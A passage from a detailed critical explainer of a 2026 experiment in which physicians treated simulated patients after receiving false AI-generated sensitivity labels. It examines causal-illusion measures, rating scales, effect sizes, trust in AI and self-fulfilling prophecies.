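The final ratings have the same problem. Lee, Chow and colleagues point out that the standard procedure assumes people start with no beliefs about the cause, and that a single rating at the end is enough to measure what they have learned. The physicians started with a belief, or at least a strong hint, because the instructions told them what the labels meant. A physician who gave a final rating of 45 for the "lowly sensitive" patients could have started at 20 and learned a good deal, or started at 45 and learned nothing. More frequent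 questions would have helped, as in the experiments on scientific instruction by Chow and colleagues, where participants estimated each patient's chances of recovery before seeing the outcome.

### Where the correct answers come from

Vinas and colleagues multiply ΔP by 100 and treat the result as the correct rating. In Experiment 1, 70 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated patients recovered, so the correct rating was 70 − 20 = 50. In Experiment 2, 70 per cent of both groups recovered, so it was 0. The correct ratings were the same for both labels because the recovery rates did not differ between them.

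Zero is easy to defend as the rating of a drug that does nothing, but 50 is more debatable because the top of the scale doesn't fit ΔP. A drug that cured everyone who took it would have a ΔP of 0.80 in Experiment 1's disease, where 20 per cent of patients recover anyway, and only 0.30 in Experiment 2's disease, where 70 per cent do. Most physicians would surely call such a drug "completely effective" and rate it 100, but by the study's standard the correct ratings would be 80 and 30.

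Another measure, which psychologists call causal power, avoids this problem. It asks how often the drug works among patients who would not have recovered without it. Of 100 untreated patients in Experiment 1, 20 recover and 80 do not. Of 100 treated patients, 70 recover, which is 50 more. If the drug harms nobody and works independently of whatever makes people recover naturally, it has cured 50 of the 80 patients it could have helped:

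(0.70 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.625

A physician who reads the question this way should answer 62.5 in Experiment 1. In Experiment 2 the numerator is 0.70 − 0.70, so the answer is still 0.

A physician might also answer with the recovery rate among treated patients, which is 70 in both experiments. This is a mistaken way to assess a drug, because it ignores what happens without treatment. But it is an understandable way to read the question, especially since the instructions had described "highly sensitive" patients in similar terms, as the ones more likely to improve with the treatment.

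| Reading of the question | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **How much does the drug add to the recovery rate? (ΔP)** | 50 | 0 |
| **How often does it cure patients who would otherwise stay ill? (causal power)** | 62.5 | 0 |
| **How many treated patients recover? (plain recovery rate)** | 70 | 70 |

Under each of these readings, the correct answer is the same for both labels. If physicians consistently rated the drug higher for "highly sensitive" patients, the recovery rates cannot justify the difference, however the physicians understood the question. The study's main comparison therefore doesn't depend on ΔP being the right measure.

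The choice of correct answer affects which patients the physicians misjudged. In Experiment 1, the average ratings were about 70 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the "lowly sensitive" ones. Physicians overrated the drug for the highly sensitive group if the correct answer is ΔP, but underrated it for the lowly sensitive group if the correct answer is the plain recovery rate. In each case, they were right about the other group.

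### Which yardstick do people use?

Two of the three authors have found that people's ratings depart from ΔP. In the headache experiments by Blanco and colleagues described earlier, people probably judged the pill by the proportional drop in headaches. A fall from 80 to 20 per cent of days received about the same rating as a fall from 40 to 10 per cent, although the first drop was twice as large in absolute terms.

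In Experiment 1, the same rule gives the same answer as causal power. The share of patients who stay ill falls from 80 to 30 per cent, a drop of 50 points, and 50/80 is 62.5 per cent. Blanco and colleagues consider proportional change a poor measure in most situations, because it depends on how common the symptom was initially and because patients often misread it. They concede that it can be better for some causes, such as those with a multiplicative effect. Their objections are reasonable, but they are about how people should judge drugs. If physicians judge drugs as these internet users did, a rating of 62 in Experiment 1 is not a sign that they misread the evidence.

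The plain recovery rate also has some support. *Interpretation of ambiguous trials along with reasoning strategy* (Béghin and Markovits, 2023) distinguishes people who estimate how likely a conclusion is from people who look for counterexamples to it. In earlier research it describes, people who estimated likelihood gave more weight to how often the outcome follows the cause, while people who looked for counterexamples gave more weight to how often it happens without the cause. Those who estimated likelihood also tended to rate treatments as more effective.

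But few people seem to report only the recovery rate. In *Thinking fast and biased*, 80 per cent of treated patients recovered, yet the average ratings were 66 and 51. In another of the 2020 headache experiments, two groups took a useless pill, and one was free of headaches on 60 per cent of days and the other on 90 per cent. Their ratings did not differ noticeably, and most participants recognised that the pill did nothing. They had an easier task than the physicians, though, because they saw all the days without the pill before the days with it.

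In Experiment 2, the physicians' average for the "highly sensitive" patients was about 68, close to the recovery rate of 70. Some physicians may have reported the recovery rate, while others may have believed the label or thought the drug was good. The average can't show how individuals reasoned.

### The wording of the question

People can know the recovery rates and still give a misleading effectiveness rating. In the first headache experiment, Blanco and colleagues also asked participants to estimate how many days with headaches someone would have in 100 days of taking the pill, and in 100 days without it. These estimates were close to the truth, and the difference between them was about the same in both groups, although one group had rated the pill as clearly more effective. The researchers caution that participants always gave the estimates after the rating, so the rating may have influenced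 the estimates.

Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023) found a similar mismatch in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*. Their participants watched a machine that sometimes lit up and sometimes gave a fictional Mr X an electric shock. In one experiment, shocks followed half the time whether the light was on or off. Participants predicted an average of 53 shocks in 100 further observations with the light on and 47 in 100 with it off, close to the correct answer of 50 for each. Yet many of them rated the light as a cause of the shocks. Ng and colleagues conclude that people have difficulty combining the two rates into a causal judgment, at least when they have had an equal chance to learn both.

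The direction of the question also matters. In *Question Framing Modulates the Cause Density and Effect Density Biases*, Camara and Livesey examined how people reason from an effect back to its cause. As the title indicates, the framing changed how strongly frequent causes and frequent effects distorted people's judgments.

The 2026 article gives the labels on the physicians' rating scale but not the full wording of the question. It also reports no questions about recovery rates, so it is unclear why participants seemed to neglect those rates, as Vinas and colleagues write. Physicians may not have noticed that untreated patients recovered just as often, or they may have noticed but not used the fact when rating the drug. The researchers could have distinguished these two problems, which might need different help, by asking "How many of 100 untreated patients would recover?"

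A rating may also reflect a general readiness to see causes. In *When is a causal illusion an illusion?*, Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2024) had people win or lose points and say each time whether their own action was responsible. Participants were right in about 80 per cent of trials but tended to say they were responsible, especially after a gain. This bias was strongest among the people who performed best, so a tendency to report causes does not mean that people cannot tell when there are none.

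### When the correct answer is the lowest possible one

In Experiment 2 the correct rating was 0, the lowest point on the scale, so physicians could overrate the drug but not underrate it. The average could therefore be correct only if every physician chose 0 for both groups.

A scale that starts at 0 can raise the average answer even when beliefs stay the same. Suppose five physicians estimate the effect of a useless drug, and most are slightly off. On a scale that allowed negative numbers, they would answer −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, and the average would be 0. On a scale that starts at 0, the first two would have to answer 0, and the average would rise to 6.

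A physician could also have good reason to think the drug was harmful. For example, a physician in Experiment 2 might treat 20 patients, of whom 13 recover (65 per cent), and leave 10 untreated, of whom 8 recover (80 per cent). The scale did not allow the physician to answer that the drug appeared to do harm. *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect*, which used the same kind of scale and calls it standard, recommends scales with negative values partly for this reason.

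Ng and colleagues measured how much the scale matters by randomly assigning people to one of two versions. One ran from no effect to "definitely causes shock", and the other also extended in the opposite direction, to "definitely prevents shock". Everyone in an experiment saw the same proportions of lights and shocks, and the lights were unrelated to the shocks.

| | One-sided scale (0 to 100) | Two-sided scale (−100 to 100) |
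|---|---|---|
| **Light on and shock given three-quarters of the time (119 people)** | 56.8 | 39.3 |
| **Light on and shock given half the time (239 people)** | 43.0 | 17.0 |

One reason for the gap is that the one-sided scale doesn't allow negative answers. Ng and colleagues also note that people tend to avoid the ends of a scale, and the correct answer on the one-sided scale is at an end. People who answer at random average 50 on a one-sided scale but 0 on a two-sided one. The illusion persisted on the two-sided scale, so it is real, but the usual method exaggerates it.

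Blanco and colleagues had discussed the choice three years earlier in their 2020 headache paper, which used a two-sided scale. They wrote that a two-sided scale captures the full range of possible answers but is harder for some participants to understand, and that both kinds of scale can reveal the usual effects. As support, they cited a study by Blanco and Matute on diseases that resolve by themselves. Ng and colleagues seem to mean the same study when they report that the illusion in its control group appeared on a one-sided scale but not on a two-sided one. A direct reply to Ng and colleagues is hard to find, and practice has changed little. *Thinking fast and biased*, published in April 2026, again used a scale from 0 to 100 with 0 as the correct answer.

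For the physicians, we therefore learn very little from a statistical test of whether the average exceeded zero. Vinas and colleagues report such tests for both labels, and it would have been surprising if either had failed. The size of the averages is more informative. They were about 68 and 47, and subtracting 26 points, the larger of the two gaps that Ng and colleagues found, still leaves 42 and 21. This is only a rough check, since a change of scale may have a different effect in a medical task, but it suggests that the scale alone did not produce the illusion.

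The scale probably did not create the difference between the labels either. A floor at 0 raises low ratings more than high ones, so it would tend to narrow the gap between the two groups.

In Experiment 1, the correct answer was 50, the middle of the scale. People may also choose 50 when they have no idea, and ratings chosen at random would average 50. An average near 50 can therefore come from physicians who learned the drug's effect accurately, physicians who learned nothing, or a mixture of the two.

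### Asking about the AI itself

Vinas and colleagues asked physicians what they thought of the AI only in Experiment 1. After the questions about the drug, participants rated how reliable the AI's sorting of the patients had been, on a five-point scale from 1 ("very unreliable") to 5 ("very reliable"). The options were not quite symmetrical, since 2 was "unreliable" but 4 was only "somewhat reliable".

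This was the most direct way for a physician to report that the labels were wrong, but the researchers used it mainly to test whether trust in the AI strengthened the label's effect. It is not ideal for that because it came after the effectiveness judgments. A physician who had just rated the drug differently for the two groups might well call the AI reliable to be consistent. So even if the two answers were correlated, it would be unclear which had influenced the other.

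Participants then filled in the General Attitudes toward AI Scale, which has 20 statements about AI in general. Twelve measure positive attitudes and eight measure negative ones, and each set gets its own score. The researchers added a twenty-first item, the attention check described earlier.

Participants rated each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), so the midpoint is 3. The results section mistakenly describes the scores as running from 0 to 5, which would put the midpoint at 2.5. The average score for negative attitudes was 2.9, which is just below neutral on the scale participants used but would be above neutral on a scale from 0 to 5.

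Vinas and colleagues had predicted that physicians with more trust in AI would show a wider gap between their two effectiveness judgments. Their published analyses instead test whether trust was related to the treatment rates. They say that neither measure influenced the effectiveness judgments either, but give no figures for this. Because they found no influence, they dropped both measures from Experiment 2, so they did not ask the physicians who had been treating patients with an ineffective drug whether they thought the AI was reliable.

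### The plans filed in advance

The researchers preregistered Experiment 1 (code dp9z-3dgm) and Experiment 2 (code mbww-mfcc) on AsPredicted, a website where scientists file dated research plans. Readers can compare the article with these plans, which makes it harder for researchers to try several analyses and report only the one that worked.

According to the article, Vinas and colleagues planned to exclude participants who failed an attention check in Experiment 1 and to compare the two labels with a repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA). They report a paired t-test instead of the ANOVA, which they say is simpler to present and leads to exactly the same conclusions.

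They are right, because with only two conditions the tests are equivalent. A paired t-test takes the difference between each person's two scores and divides the average difference by its standard error, a measure of how much that average would vary from sample to sample. Suppose four physicians' treatment rates differ between the labels by 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. The average difference is 0.3 and its standard error is about 0.082, so *t* is about 3.67. The ANOVA compares the variation between the labels with the variation in how individuals respond to them. Here it gives *F* = 13.5, which is *t* squared, and both tests give the same *p*-value. With three or more labels, a single t-test could not replace the ANOVA.

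Vinas and colleagues do not name the test they planned for Experiment 2, though they also report paired t-tests there. They use correlations between treatment rates and effectiveness judgments to suggest how the label affected what physicians believed, but do not say whether either experiment's plan included those correlations.

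## What did the physicians do and conclude?

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug more often to patients labelled "highly sensitive" and rated it more effective for them, as Vinas and colleagues had predicted. The table shows the averages, with standard deviations (how much physicians differed from one another) in brackets.

| | "Highly sensitive" | "Lowly sensitive" | Difference | *t* | Effect size *d* |
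|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: treatment rate** | 0.893 (0.156) | 0.557 (0.298) | 0.336 | 9.35 | 0.91 |
| **Experiment 1: effectiveness judgment** | 69.5 (14.7) | 51.0 (24.3) | 18.5 | 7.19 | 0.70 |
| **Experiment 2: treatment rate** | 0.783 (0.218) | 0.368 (0.309) | 0.415 | 10.29 | 0.95 |
| **Experiment 2: effectiveness judgment** | 67.6 (16.6) | 47.2 (24.7) | 20.4 | 7.44 | 0.69 |

In Experiment 1, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" ones. In Experiment 2, the numbers were about 23 and 11.

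In Experiment 1, the ten missing doses meant that about five fewer "lowly sensitive" patients recovered per physician, since each dose raised a patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points. Vinas and colleagues describe this as potential discrimination against a group that would have benefited. In Experiment 2, withholding the drug did no harm, but they worry that in real life a useless treatment might replace one that works.

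All four differences are statistically significant (*p* < .001 for each). If the labels had no effect, fewer than one study in 1,000 would produce a difference this large. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap between the two ratings, calculated from the *t*-values, is about 13 to 24 points in Experiment 1 and about 15 to 26 in Experiment 2.

### What an effect size of 0.7 or 0.9 means

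The effect size *d* in the table is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the individual differences. In Experiment 1, physicians rated the drug an average of 18.5 points higher for "highly sensitive" patients, and this gap had a standard deviation of about 26.4 across physicians, so *d* is 18.5 / 26.4 = 0.70. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* describes this version of *d* as a signal-to-noise measure. Unlike *t*, *d* doesn't tend to grow because a study has more participants.

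Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, explains how to convert such a number to a percentage of people. If the individual differences follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a *d* of 0.7 means that about 76 per cent of physicians rated the drug higher for the "highly sensitive" group, and a *d* of 0.9 means that about 82 per cent treated that group more often.

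By the usual benchmarks, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one, though Lakens warns that these values are arbitrary. For comparisons with other studies, he generally recommends a different version of *d*, such as one that divides by the average standard deviation of the two sets of scores. Dividing by that average gives larger values for the physicians' effects, about 0.95 and 0.99 for the ratings and about 1.5 and 1.6 for the treatment rates.

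### How close were the ratings to the correct answers?

In Experiment 1, the study's correct answer was 50 for both groups. The physicians' average was almost exactly right for the "lowly sensitive" patients, at 51.0, but nearly 20 points too high for the "highly sensitive" patients. Viñas told DHInsights that physicians had judged the treatment "highly effective" for one group and "moderately effective" for the other. The "moderately effective" judgment was correct by the study's standard.

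The physicians' answers varied widely around the average of 51. With a standard deviation of 24.3 and a roughly bell-shaped distribution, only about a third of the answers would have been within 10 points of that average. The physicians agreed more about the "highly sensitive" patients, on whom they had tried the drug more often.

If the correct answer is instead 62.5 (the causal power measure, which counts only patients who would otherwise have stayed ill), physicians overrated the drug by 7 points for one group and underrated it by 11.5 for the other.

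In Experiment 2, the drug had no effect, so the correct answer was 0 and both averages were far too high. In Experiment 1, the drug had raised the recovery rate from 20 to 70 per cent, a true effectiveness of 50 points. Yet the average ratings in Experiment 2 were only 1.9 points lower for the "highly sensitive" patients and 3.8 points lower for the others. Differences this small could easily arise by chance between two samples of physicians.

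The physicians' behaviour changed more than their ratings. They gave the drug to about 73 per cent of all patients in Experiment 1 and 58 per cent in Experiment 2. The drop is too large to plausibly be due to chance for either label, although the two samples may have differed in other ways.

This may be because physicians responded to what happened when they withheld the drug. In Experiment 1, untreated patients usually stayed ill, which is a good reason to treat the next patient. In Experiment 2, most untreated patients recovered, so withholding the drug seemed harmless. This explanation is simpler than supposing that physicians partly noticed that the second drug was useless, since they could respond this way without concluding that it did nothing.

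Some physicians may have reported the recovery rate among treated patients (70 per cent in both experiments), as suggested earlier. That would explain why the average ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 and hardly changed. But treated "lowly sensitive" patients recovered at the same rate, and the average ratings for them were only 51.0 and 47.2, so something else must have lowered those averages.

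One possible explanation for the ratings is the number of treated patients whom physicians saw recover. Yarritu and Matute note that people tend to give these cases the most weight. Based on the treatment rates, the average physician would have seen about 19 treated "highly sensitive" patients recover in Experiment 1 and 16 in Experiment 2, compared with 12 and 8 "lowly sensitive" ones. The four average ratings fall in the same order. This is only weak evidence, because physicians who believed the labels would also have rated the drug higher for the "highly sensitive" patients.

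### Did giving more doses lead to higher ratings?

Vinas and colleagues also checked whether physicians who more often treated a group rated the drug as more effective for that group. They calculated four correlations, which can range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.

| Correlation between treatment rate and judgment | "Highly sensitive" | "Lowly sensitive" |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | 0.147 (*p* = .134) | 0.40 (*p* < .001) |
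| **Experiment 2** | 0.234 (*p* = .011) | 0.568 (*p* < .001) |

The relationship was clearest for the "lowly sensitive" patients. In Experiment 2, differences in treatment rate could statistically account for about a third of the variation in the ratings for these patients (0.568 squared is 0.32).

Vinas and colleagues suggest that physicians rated the drug differently for the two groups because they had given them different numbers of doses, but add that their design cannot prove this. A physician who gives many doses sees many recoveries and may therefore rate the drug highly. The reverse could also happen, since a physician who comes to believe in the drug will give it more often. The label could also affect both, since a physician who accepts from the start that "lowly sensitive" patients benefit little may give them few doses and a low rating, without the doses having affected the rating.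 Doses and ratings would be positively correlated in all three cases.

Experiments in which researchers control the treatment rate can separate these possibilities, and they confirm that frequent use strengthens the illusion. *Illusions of causality*, a 2015 review by Matute and colleagues, compares useless treatments present in 75 and 25 per cent of cases. *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment* describes experiments that changed the rate by instructing people or limiting the supply. So the doses probably did affect the physicians' ratings to some extent, at least in Experiment 2.

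They are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the 2025 study, Vinas and colleagues analysed how the randomly assigned drug budget affected ratings. With a useless drug and patients labelled "non-sensitive", the treatment rate explained about 62 per cent of the budget's effect. The remainder was not statistically significant (*p* = .07), and the researchers called the mediation total, but 38 per cent is hard to dismiss. The analysis also concerned the effect of the budget, so it can't show how the label affects ratings. The other 2025 experiment is more informative about the label because, as described earlier, participants with an ample budget treated both groups about equally often and still rated the drug differently.

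The weakest of the physicians' four correlations was for the "highly sensitive" patients in Experiment 1, whose ratings, Vinas and colleagues write, did not depend on the number of doses. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.05 to 0.33, so a moderate relationship remains possible. A correlation would also have been hard to detect because most physicians gave the drug to nearly all these patients, so the number of doses barely varied.

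### Did trust in AI matter?

After treating 60 patients in Experiment 1, physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average (standard deviation 1.05), between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Their general attitudes to AI averaged 3.7 (0.696) on the positive scale and 2.9 (0.627) on the negative scale. Physicians with more positive attitudes tended to rate this AI as more reliable (correlation 0.374), but negative attitudes were unrelated to perceived reliability (−0.012).

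Vinas and colleagues had expected the label to have a larger effect on physicians who trusted AI more. They found no significant evidence of this:

| Did the gap between treatment rates depend on ... | *F* | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| **perceived reliability of this AI?** | *F*(1, 97) = 0.039 | .843 |
| **positive attitudes to AI?** | *F*(1, 102) = 3.28 | .073 |
| **negative attitudes to AI?** | *F*(1, 102) = 2.15 | .146 |

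The result for perceived reliability is close to zero, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.02. The results for attitudes are less clear because they correspond to correlations of about 0.18 and 0.14, which could easily go undetected in a sample of this size. Vinas and colleagues don't report their direction, so the physicians who liked AI may have followed the labels slightly more or slightly less than the others.

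The attitude tests seem to include all 105 physicians, while the reliability test, as noted earlier, seems to leave out six.

Adding the reliability scores to the analysis lowers the *F* for the label's effect on treatment rates from about 87 (9.35 squared) to 5.6. This is probably because the software estimated the effect for a hypothetical physician who gave the AI a reliability score of 0, which is outside the scale, rather than because trust in the AI explains most of the effect. Estimates so far from the scores physicians actually gave are very imprecise. A rough reconstruction from the published averages gives an *F* close to the one reported.

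These tests concern treatment rates, although the original prediction was about effectiveness judgments. At the start of Experiment 2, Vinas and colleagues describe the prediction as mainly about doses. They give no figures for the effectiveness judgments, so readers can't tell whether that null result was as clear as the one for perceived reliability or as uncertain as those for attitudes.

Vinas and colleagues suggest that the questionnaires may have missed implicit attitudes, which people do not recognise in themselves and which guide their behaviour automatically unless they deliberately override them. A physician might express doubts about AI in a questionnaire and still follow its labels by habit. This is possible, but the study did not measure implicit attitudes, and they are not needed to explain the result. The participants in the 2025 study followed false labels that nobody had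 attributed to an AI, so labels can influence people whatever they think of AI.

### How many physicians followed the labels?

Vinas and colleagues write that "most physicians in our sample" gave more doses to the "highly sensitive" patients and gave higher ratings for those patients. They also write that most participants did not use the recoveries to override the AI. These are claims about individuals, but the article reports only group averages, not how many physicians treated or rated both groups alike.

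The average gap in ratings doesn't show how many physicians rated the drug differently for the two groups. Suppose 35 of the 105 physicians in Experiment 1 had rated it 56 points higher for the "highly sensitive" patients, while the other two-thirds had correctly concluded that the labels made no difference and rated it the same for both groups. The average gap would be 18.7 points and the effect size 0.70, almost identical to the real results.

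This invented case is also the extreme one. Given the published averages and standard deviations, at least about a third of physicians in each experiment must have rated the drug higher for the "highly sensitive" patients. By the same calculation, at least 45 per cent in Experiment 1 and 47 per cent in Experiment 2 treated those patients more often. The true shares are probably well above these minimums. The bell-curve estimates of 76 and 82 per cent may be about right, but they assume a smooth spread of differences, which would be wrong if many physicians gave both groups the same rating.

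Most of the physicians in Experiment 2 believed that the useless drug worked for the "highly sensitive" patients. From the published figures, at least 53 per cent must have rated it above 50, the point marked "moderately effective", for these patients.

The standard deviations also suggest that physicians differed in how closely they followed the labels. A formula from Lakens puts the correlation between each physician's two treatment rates at about −0.24 in Experiment 1 and −0.36 in Experiment 2. Physicians who gave the drug to more "highly sensitive" patients therefore tended to give it to fewer "lowly sensitive" ones. If physicians had differed only in how readily they treated patients, the correlations would have been positive. Some physicians probably followed the labels closely while others treated the two groups much more evenly. The individual data that Vinas and colleagues deposited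 on the Open Science Framework would show how many did each.

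## Could the physicians have worked out that the AI was wrong?

In principle, they could have. The recoveries gave physicians some reason to doubt the labels in Experiment 1 and very good reason to doubt the drug in Experiment 2. But in Experiment 1, the most obvious evidence, the number of patients in each group who recovered, made the false labels look right.

### What an average physician saw

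Vinas and colleagues do not report how many recoveries the physicians saw. The table below gives estimates, calculated by multiplying the published average treatment rates by the programmed recovery rates. The estimates therefore describe a hypothetical physician who treats exactly the average number of patients and whose patients recover at exactly the programmed rates.

| | Treated | Treated and recovered | Untreated | Untreated and recovered | All recoveries, out of 30 |
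|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1, "highly sensitive"** | 26.8 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 19.4 |
| **Experiment 1, "lowly sensitive"** | 16.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 14.4 |
| **Experiment 2, "highly sensitive"** | 23.5 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 21.0 |
| **Experiment 2, "lowly sensitive"** | 11.0 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 13.3 | 21.0 |

In Experiment 1, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with 14 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" ones. This difference arose because the physicians gave the first group ten more doses of a working drug, not because the labels predicted who would recover. But a physician who looked only at which group did better would conclude that the AI had been right. If the software decided each recovery by an independent draw, a physician who treated at these rates had about a 90 per cent chance of seeing more recoveries among the "highly sensitive" patients.

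As percentages, those totals are 65 and 48, close to the physicians' average effectiveness ratings of 69.5 and 51.0. But the physicians probably weren't just reporting how many patients in each group got better, because in Experiment 2, 70 per cent of both groups recovered and the average ratings were still about 20 points apart.

To work out that the labels in Experiment 1 were wrong, a physician had to compare the two groups' recovery rates among treated patients only. About 19 of 27 treated patients recovered in one group and 12 of 17 in the other, or 70 per cent each. If the "lowly sensitive" patients had really responded less to the drug, a smaller share of those who took it should have recovered.

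This comparison only works if both groups recover equally often without the drug. Raising a group's recovery rate from 0 to 70 per cent is a larger effect than raising it from 20 to 70. The average physician had only three untreated "highly sensitive" patients to check whether the groups' untreated recovery rates matched. But it was reasonable to assume that the groups were otherwise alike, because the instructions, as the article describes them, presented them as differing in their response to treatment.

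In Experiment 2, the "lowly sensitive" group received fewer than half as many doses as the other group but recovered just as often. That could have made physicians suspicious even if they didn't look at the treated patients separately.

### How far could bad luck mislead a physician?

The standard error shows how far chance could distort the ΔP that a physician saw. For the "highly sensitive" patients in Experiment 1, if the draws were independent, the standard error of ΔP is:

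√(0.7 × 0.3 / 26.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 3.2) ≈ 0.24

The true value of ΔP was 0.50, but an average physician could easily have seen anything from about 0.25 to 0.75. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the recovery rate among the three untreated patients. About half of the physicians who left three patients untreated would see none of them recover. If 70 per cent of their treated patients recovered, their ΔP would be 0.70, and a rating of 70 would accurately describe what they had seen. Most of the others would see one untreated patient recover and get a ΔP of about 0.37.

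For the "lowly sensitive" patients, the standard error was only 0.16. That is about as small as it can be with 30 patients, because the average physician treated 17 of them and left 13 untreated. Chow and colleagues describe an even split as the best basis for comparing what happens with and without a treatment. So the physicians had better evidence about the drug's effect in the group they treated less, and their average rating for that group was almost exactly right. This may be a coincidence, because the physicians in Experiment 2 also had a good mix of treated and untreated "lowly sensitive" patients, but their average rating was 47 points too high.

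The software may have limited this kind of luck, as Vinas and colleagues did in their 2025 study. But even perfect control could not have produced a 20 per cent recovery rate among three untreated patients. Twenty per cent of three is 0.6, so a physician would have seen either no recoveries or one.

Luck cannot explain the averages, though. It would have led some physicians to overrate the drug and others to underrate it, and across more than 100 people these errors should largely cancel out. *Reducing the causal illusion* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025), which used a similar task, makes the same argument and describes such deviations as normally small and random.

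The results people happen to see do affect their judgments to some extent. In the experiments on scientific instruction, Chow and colleagues calculated the ΔP each participant had encountered, leaving out those who treated everyone or no one. Participants who encountered a higher ΔP tended to rate the drug more highly, but the correlations were modest (0.20 and 0.29). How often participants had given the drug also predicted their ratings, even after accounting for the ΔP they had encountered.

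How strongly the recoveries counted against the labels also depends on what a physician took "lowly sensitive" to mean, since the instructions, as described in the article, gave no number. Suppose it meant that only 40 per cent of these patients would recover with the drug, compared with 70 per cent of the others. Seeing 12 of 17 recover is about 26 times as likely at a true rate of 70 per cent as at 40 per cent, which is strong evidence against the AI. But if "lowly sensitive" meant 60 per cent, the same result is only 1.5 times as likely at 70 per cent as at 60 per cent, which is very weak evidence against the AI.

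### How acting on the label changes the evidence

The labels in Experiment 1 were meaningless, but a physician who followed them would understandably come to see them as accurate. A physician who reads "lowly sensitive" gives fewer doses, and because the drug works, fewer of those patients recover. The physician then remembers that the group did badly, which fits the label and makes the next dose less likely.

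*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) warns that models that predict patients' outcomes can also do harm in this way when doctors use them to decide on treatment. It recommends that monitoring focus more on how a model changes treatment and outcomes than on how well it predicts. For example, if a hospital checked the invented AI in Experiment 1 by whether "highly sensitive" patients recovered more often than others, it would find recovery rates of 65 per cent against 48 and might well approve the AI.

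A false label can also survive through the "hot stove effect", described in *The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026). A bad first experience with an option leads people to avoid it, so they never find out that they were wrong. A physician might try the drug on two "lowly sensitive" patients and see both stay ill, which would happen 9 per cent of the time. That seems to confirm the label, and the physician may stop treating the group. The same bad start with "highly sensitive" patients would probably do little damage, because a physician who believes the label keeps treating them and soon sees recoveries.

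Whether people get stuck like this seems to depend on the situation. Vanlooy and colleagues had people draw balls repeatedly from two bags with identical contents, after a first stage designed to make one bag seem better. The researchers found no lasting bias when people were drawing to win money. When people were drawing to avoid something unpleasant, the bias persisted in both their choices and their estimates of the odds. In earlier work that the paper describes, which mixed gains and losses, people corrected the false impression when good outcomes were rare but kept it when good outcomes were common. It is unclear which of these situations is closest to treating patients, since a recovery is both a success and the end of something bad.

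Unlike ordinary luck, the hot stove effect could also bias the averages, because people who start badly stop collecting evidence while people who start well carry on. This probably wasn't a large problem here. Chow and colleagues also let participants choose whom to treat, and the average ΔP those participants encountered was close to the true value of zero. The comparison is imperfect because their patients had no labels.

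Experiment 2 did not produce these misleading recovery totals. The drug was useless, so withholding it made no one worse, and the "lowly sensitive" group did as well as the other. Physicians who followed the labels also collected better evidence against the drug, because they saw about 19 "lowly sensitive" patients go without it and about 13 of them recover. If the misleading totals had been the main reason for the gap between the ratings in Experiment 1, the gap should have shrunk in Experiment 2. Instead, it was slightly larger (20.4 points, against 18.5 in Experiment 1). The two experiments used different physicians, but this is still a good reason to think that most of the gap came from something else, such as the label itself or the larger number of treated "highly sensitive" patients whom physicians saw recover.

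### Healing patients or learning about the drug

Testing a drug means leaving some patients untreated, so fewer recover if the drug works. In Experiment 1, leaving a patient untreated lowered their chance of recovery by 50 percentage points on average. A physician who treated all 60 patients would see about 42 recoveries, and one who treated half of each group, the best plan for measuring the drug's effect, would see about 27. The average physician saw about 34.

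Of the eight recoveries that the average physician gave up, between six and seven were in the "lowly sensitive" group. Across all 105 physicians, about 700 fictitious patients in this group stayed ill because they did not get a drug that would have helped them. If the physicians had merely treated this group as often as the other, about 530 more of its patients would have recovered.

The need to forgo some recoveries in order to learn does not explain all of this. Physicians did need untreated patients to find out whether the drug worked at all, but to find out whether the labels were true, they needed to give the drug to plenty of patients in both groups. A physician who treated everyone would have healed the most people and seen about 21 recoveries in each group, a fairly clear sign that the two groups responded alike. In Experiment 1, then, giving the drug to fewer "lowly sensitive" patients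 was worse both for healing patients and for checking the AI.

Although the task mentioned no cost or side effects, physicians may have withheld the drug from some patients out of professional habit. Real drugs usually have side effects, and the instructions called this one unproven. A doctor who is told that a patient will probably benefit little from an experimental drug has a decent reason not to prescribe it. Other physicians may have deliberately left some patients untreated for comparison, and it would be natural to choose those who seemed likely to benefit least.

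In Experiment 2, leaving patients untreated cost nothing, but the physicians could not know this in advance.

People behave differently when they are asked to learn whether a treatment works and told how to find out. In the last experiment of *Reducing the causal illusion*, Vinas and colleagues gave 200 internet users 30 patients and a useless drug to treat them with. They asked some participants to cure as many patients as possible and others to find out whether the drug worked. They also warned the second group about the usual mistake and explained that they should compare recoveries with and without the drug. The second group gave fewer doses and rated the drug as less effective. The improvement was clear only among participants with an ample budget, who otherwise tended to treat more patients. Because the researchers changed the goal and the advice together, they could not tell which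 had helped. As far as the article reports, the physicians received no such advice.

### Bias or sensible trust?

Following the label may have been reasonable, since physicians had nothing else to tell patients apart. Vinas and colleagues accept that physicians, who learn to follow protocols, might have been showing "contextually appropriate deference" to the AI rather than failing to learn. They concede that their findings cannot fully separate bias from adaptive behaviour.

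The researchers reply that trust in the AI might justify the physicians' treatment decisions, but that the recoveries "should have warned participants that something was wrong with the system". They argue that, at the very least, the final effectiveness ratings should have followed the evidence more closely.

This reply is weaker than it looks for Experiment 1. The totals agreed with the labels, so the only sign that the AI was wrong was in the comparison between treated patients. How much that comparison should have changed a physician's mind depends on how much the physician already trusted the AI.

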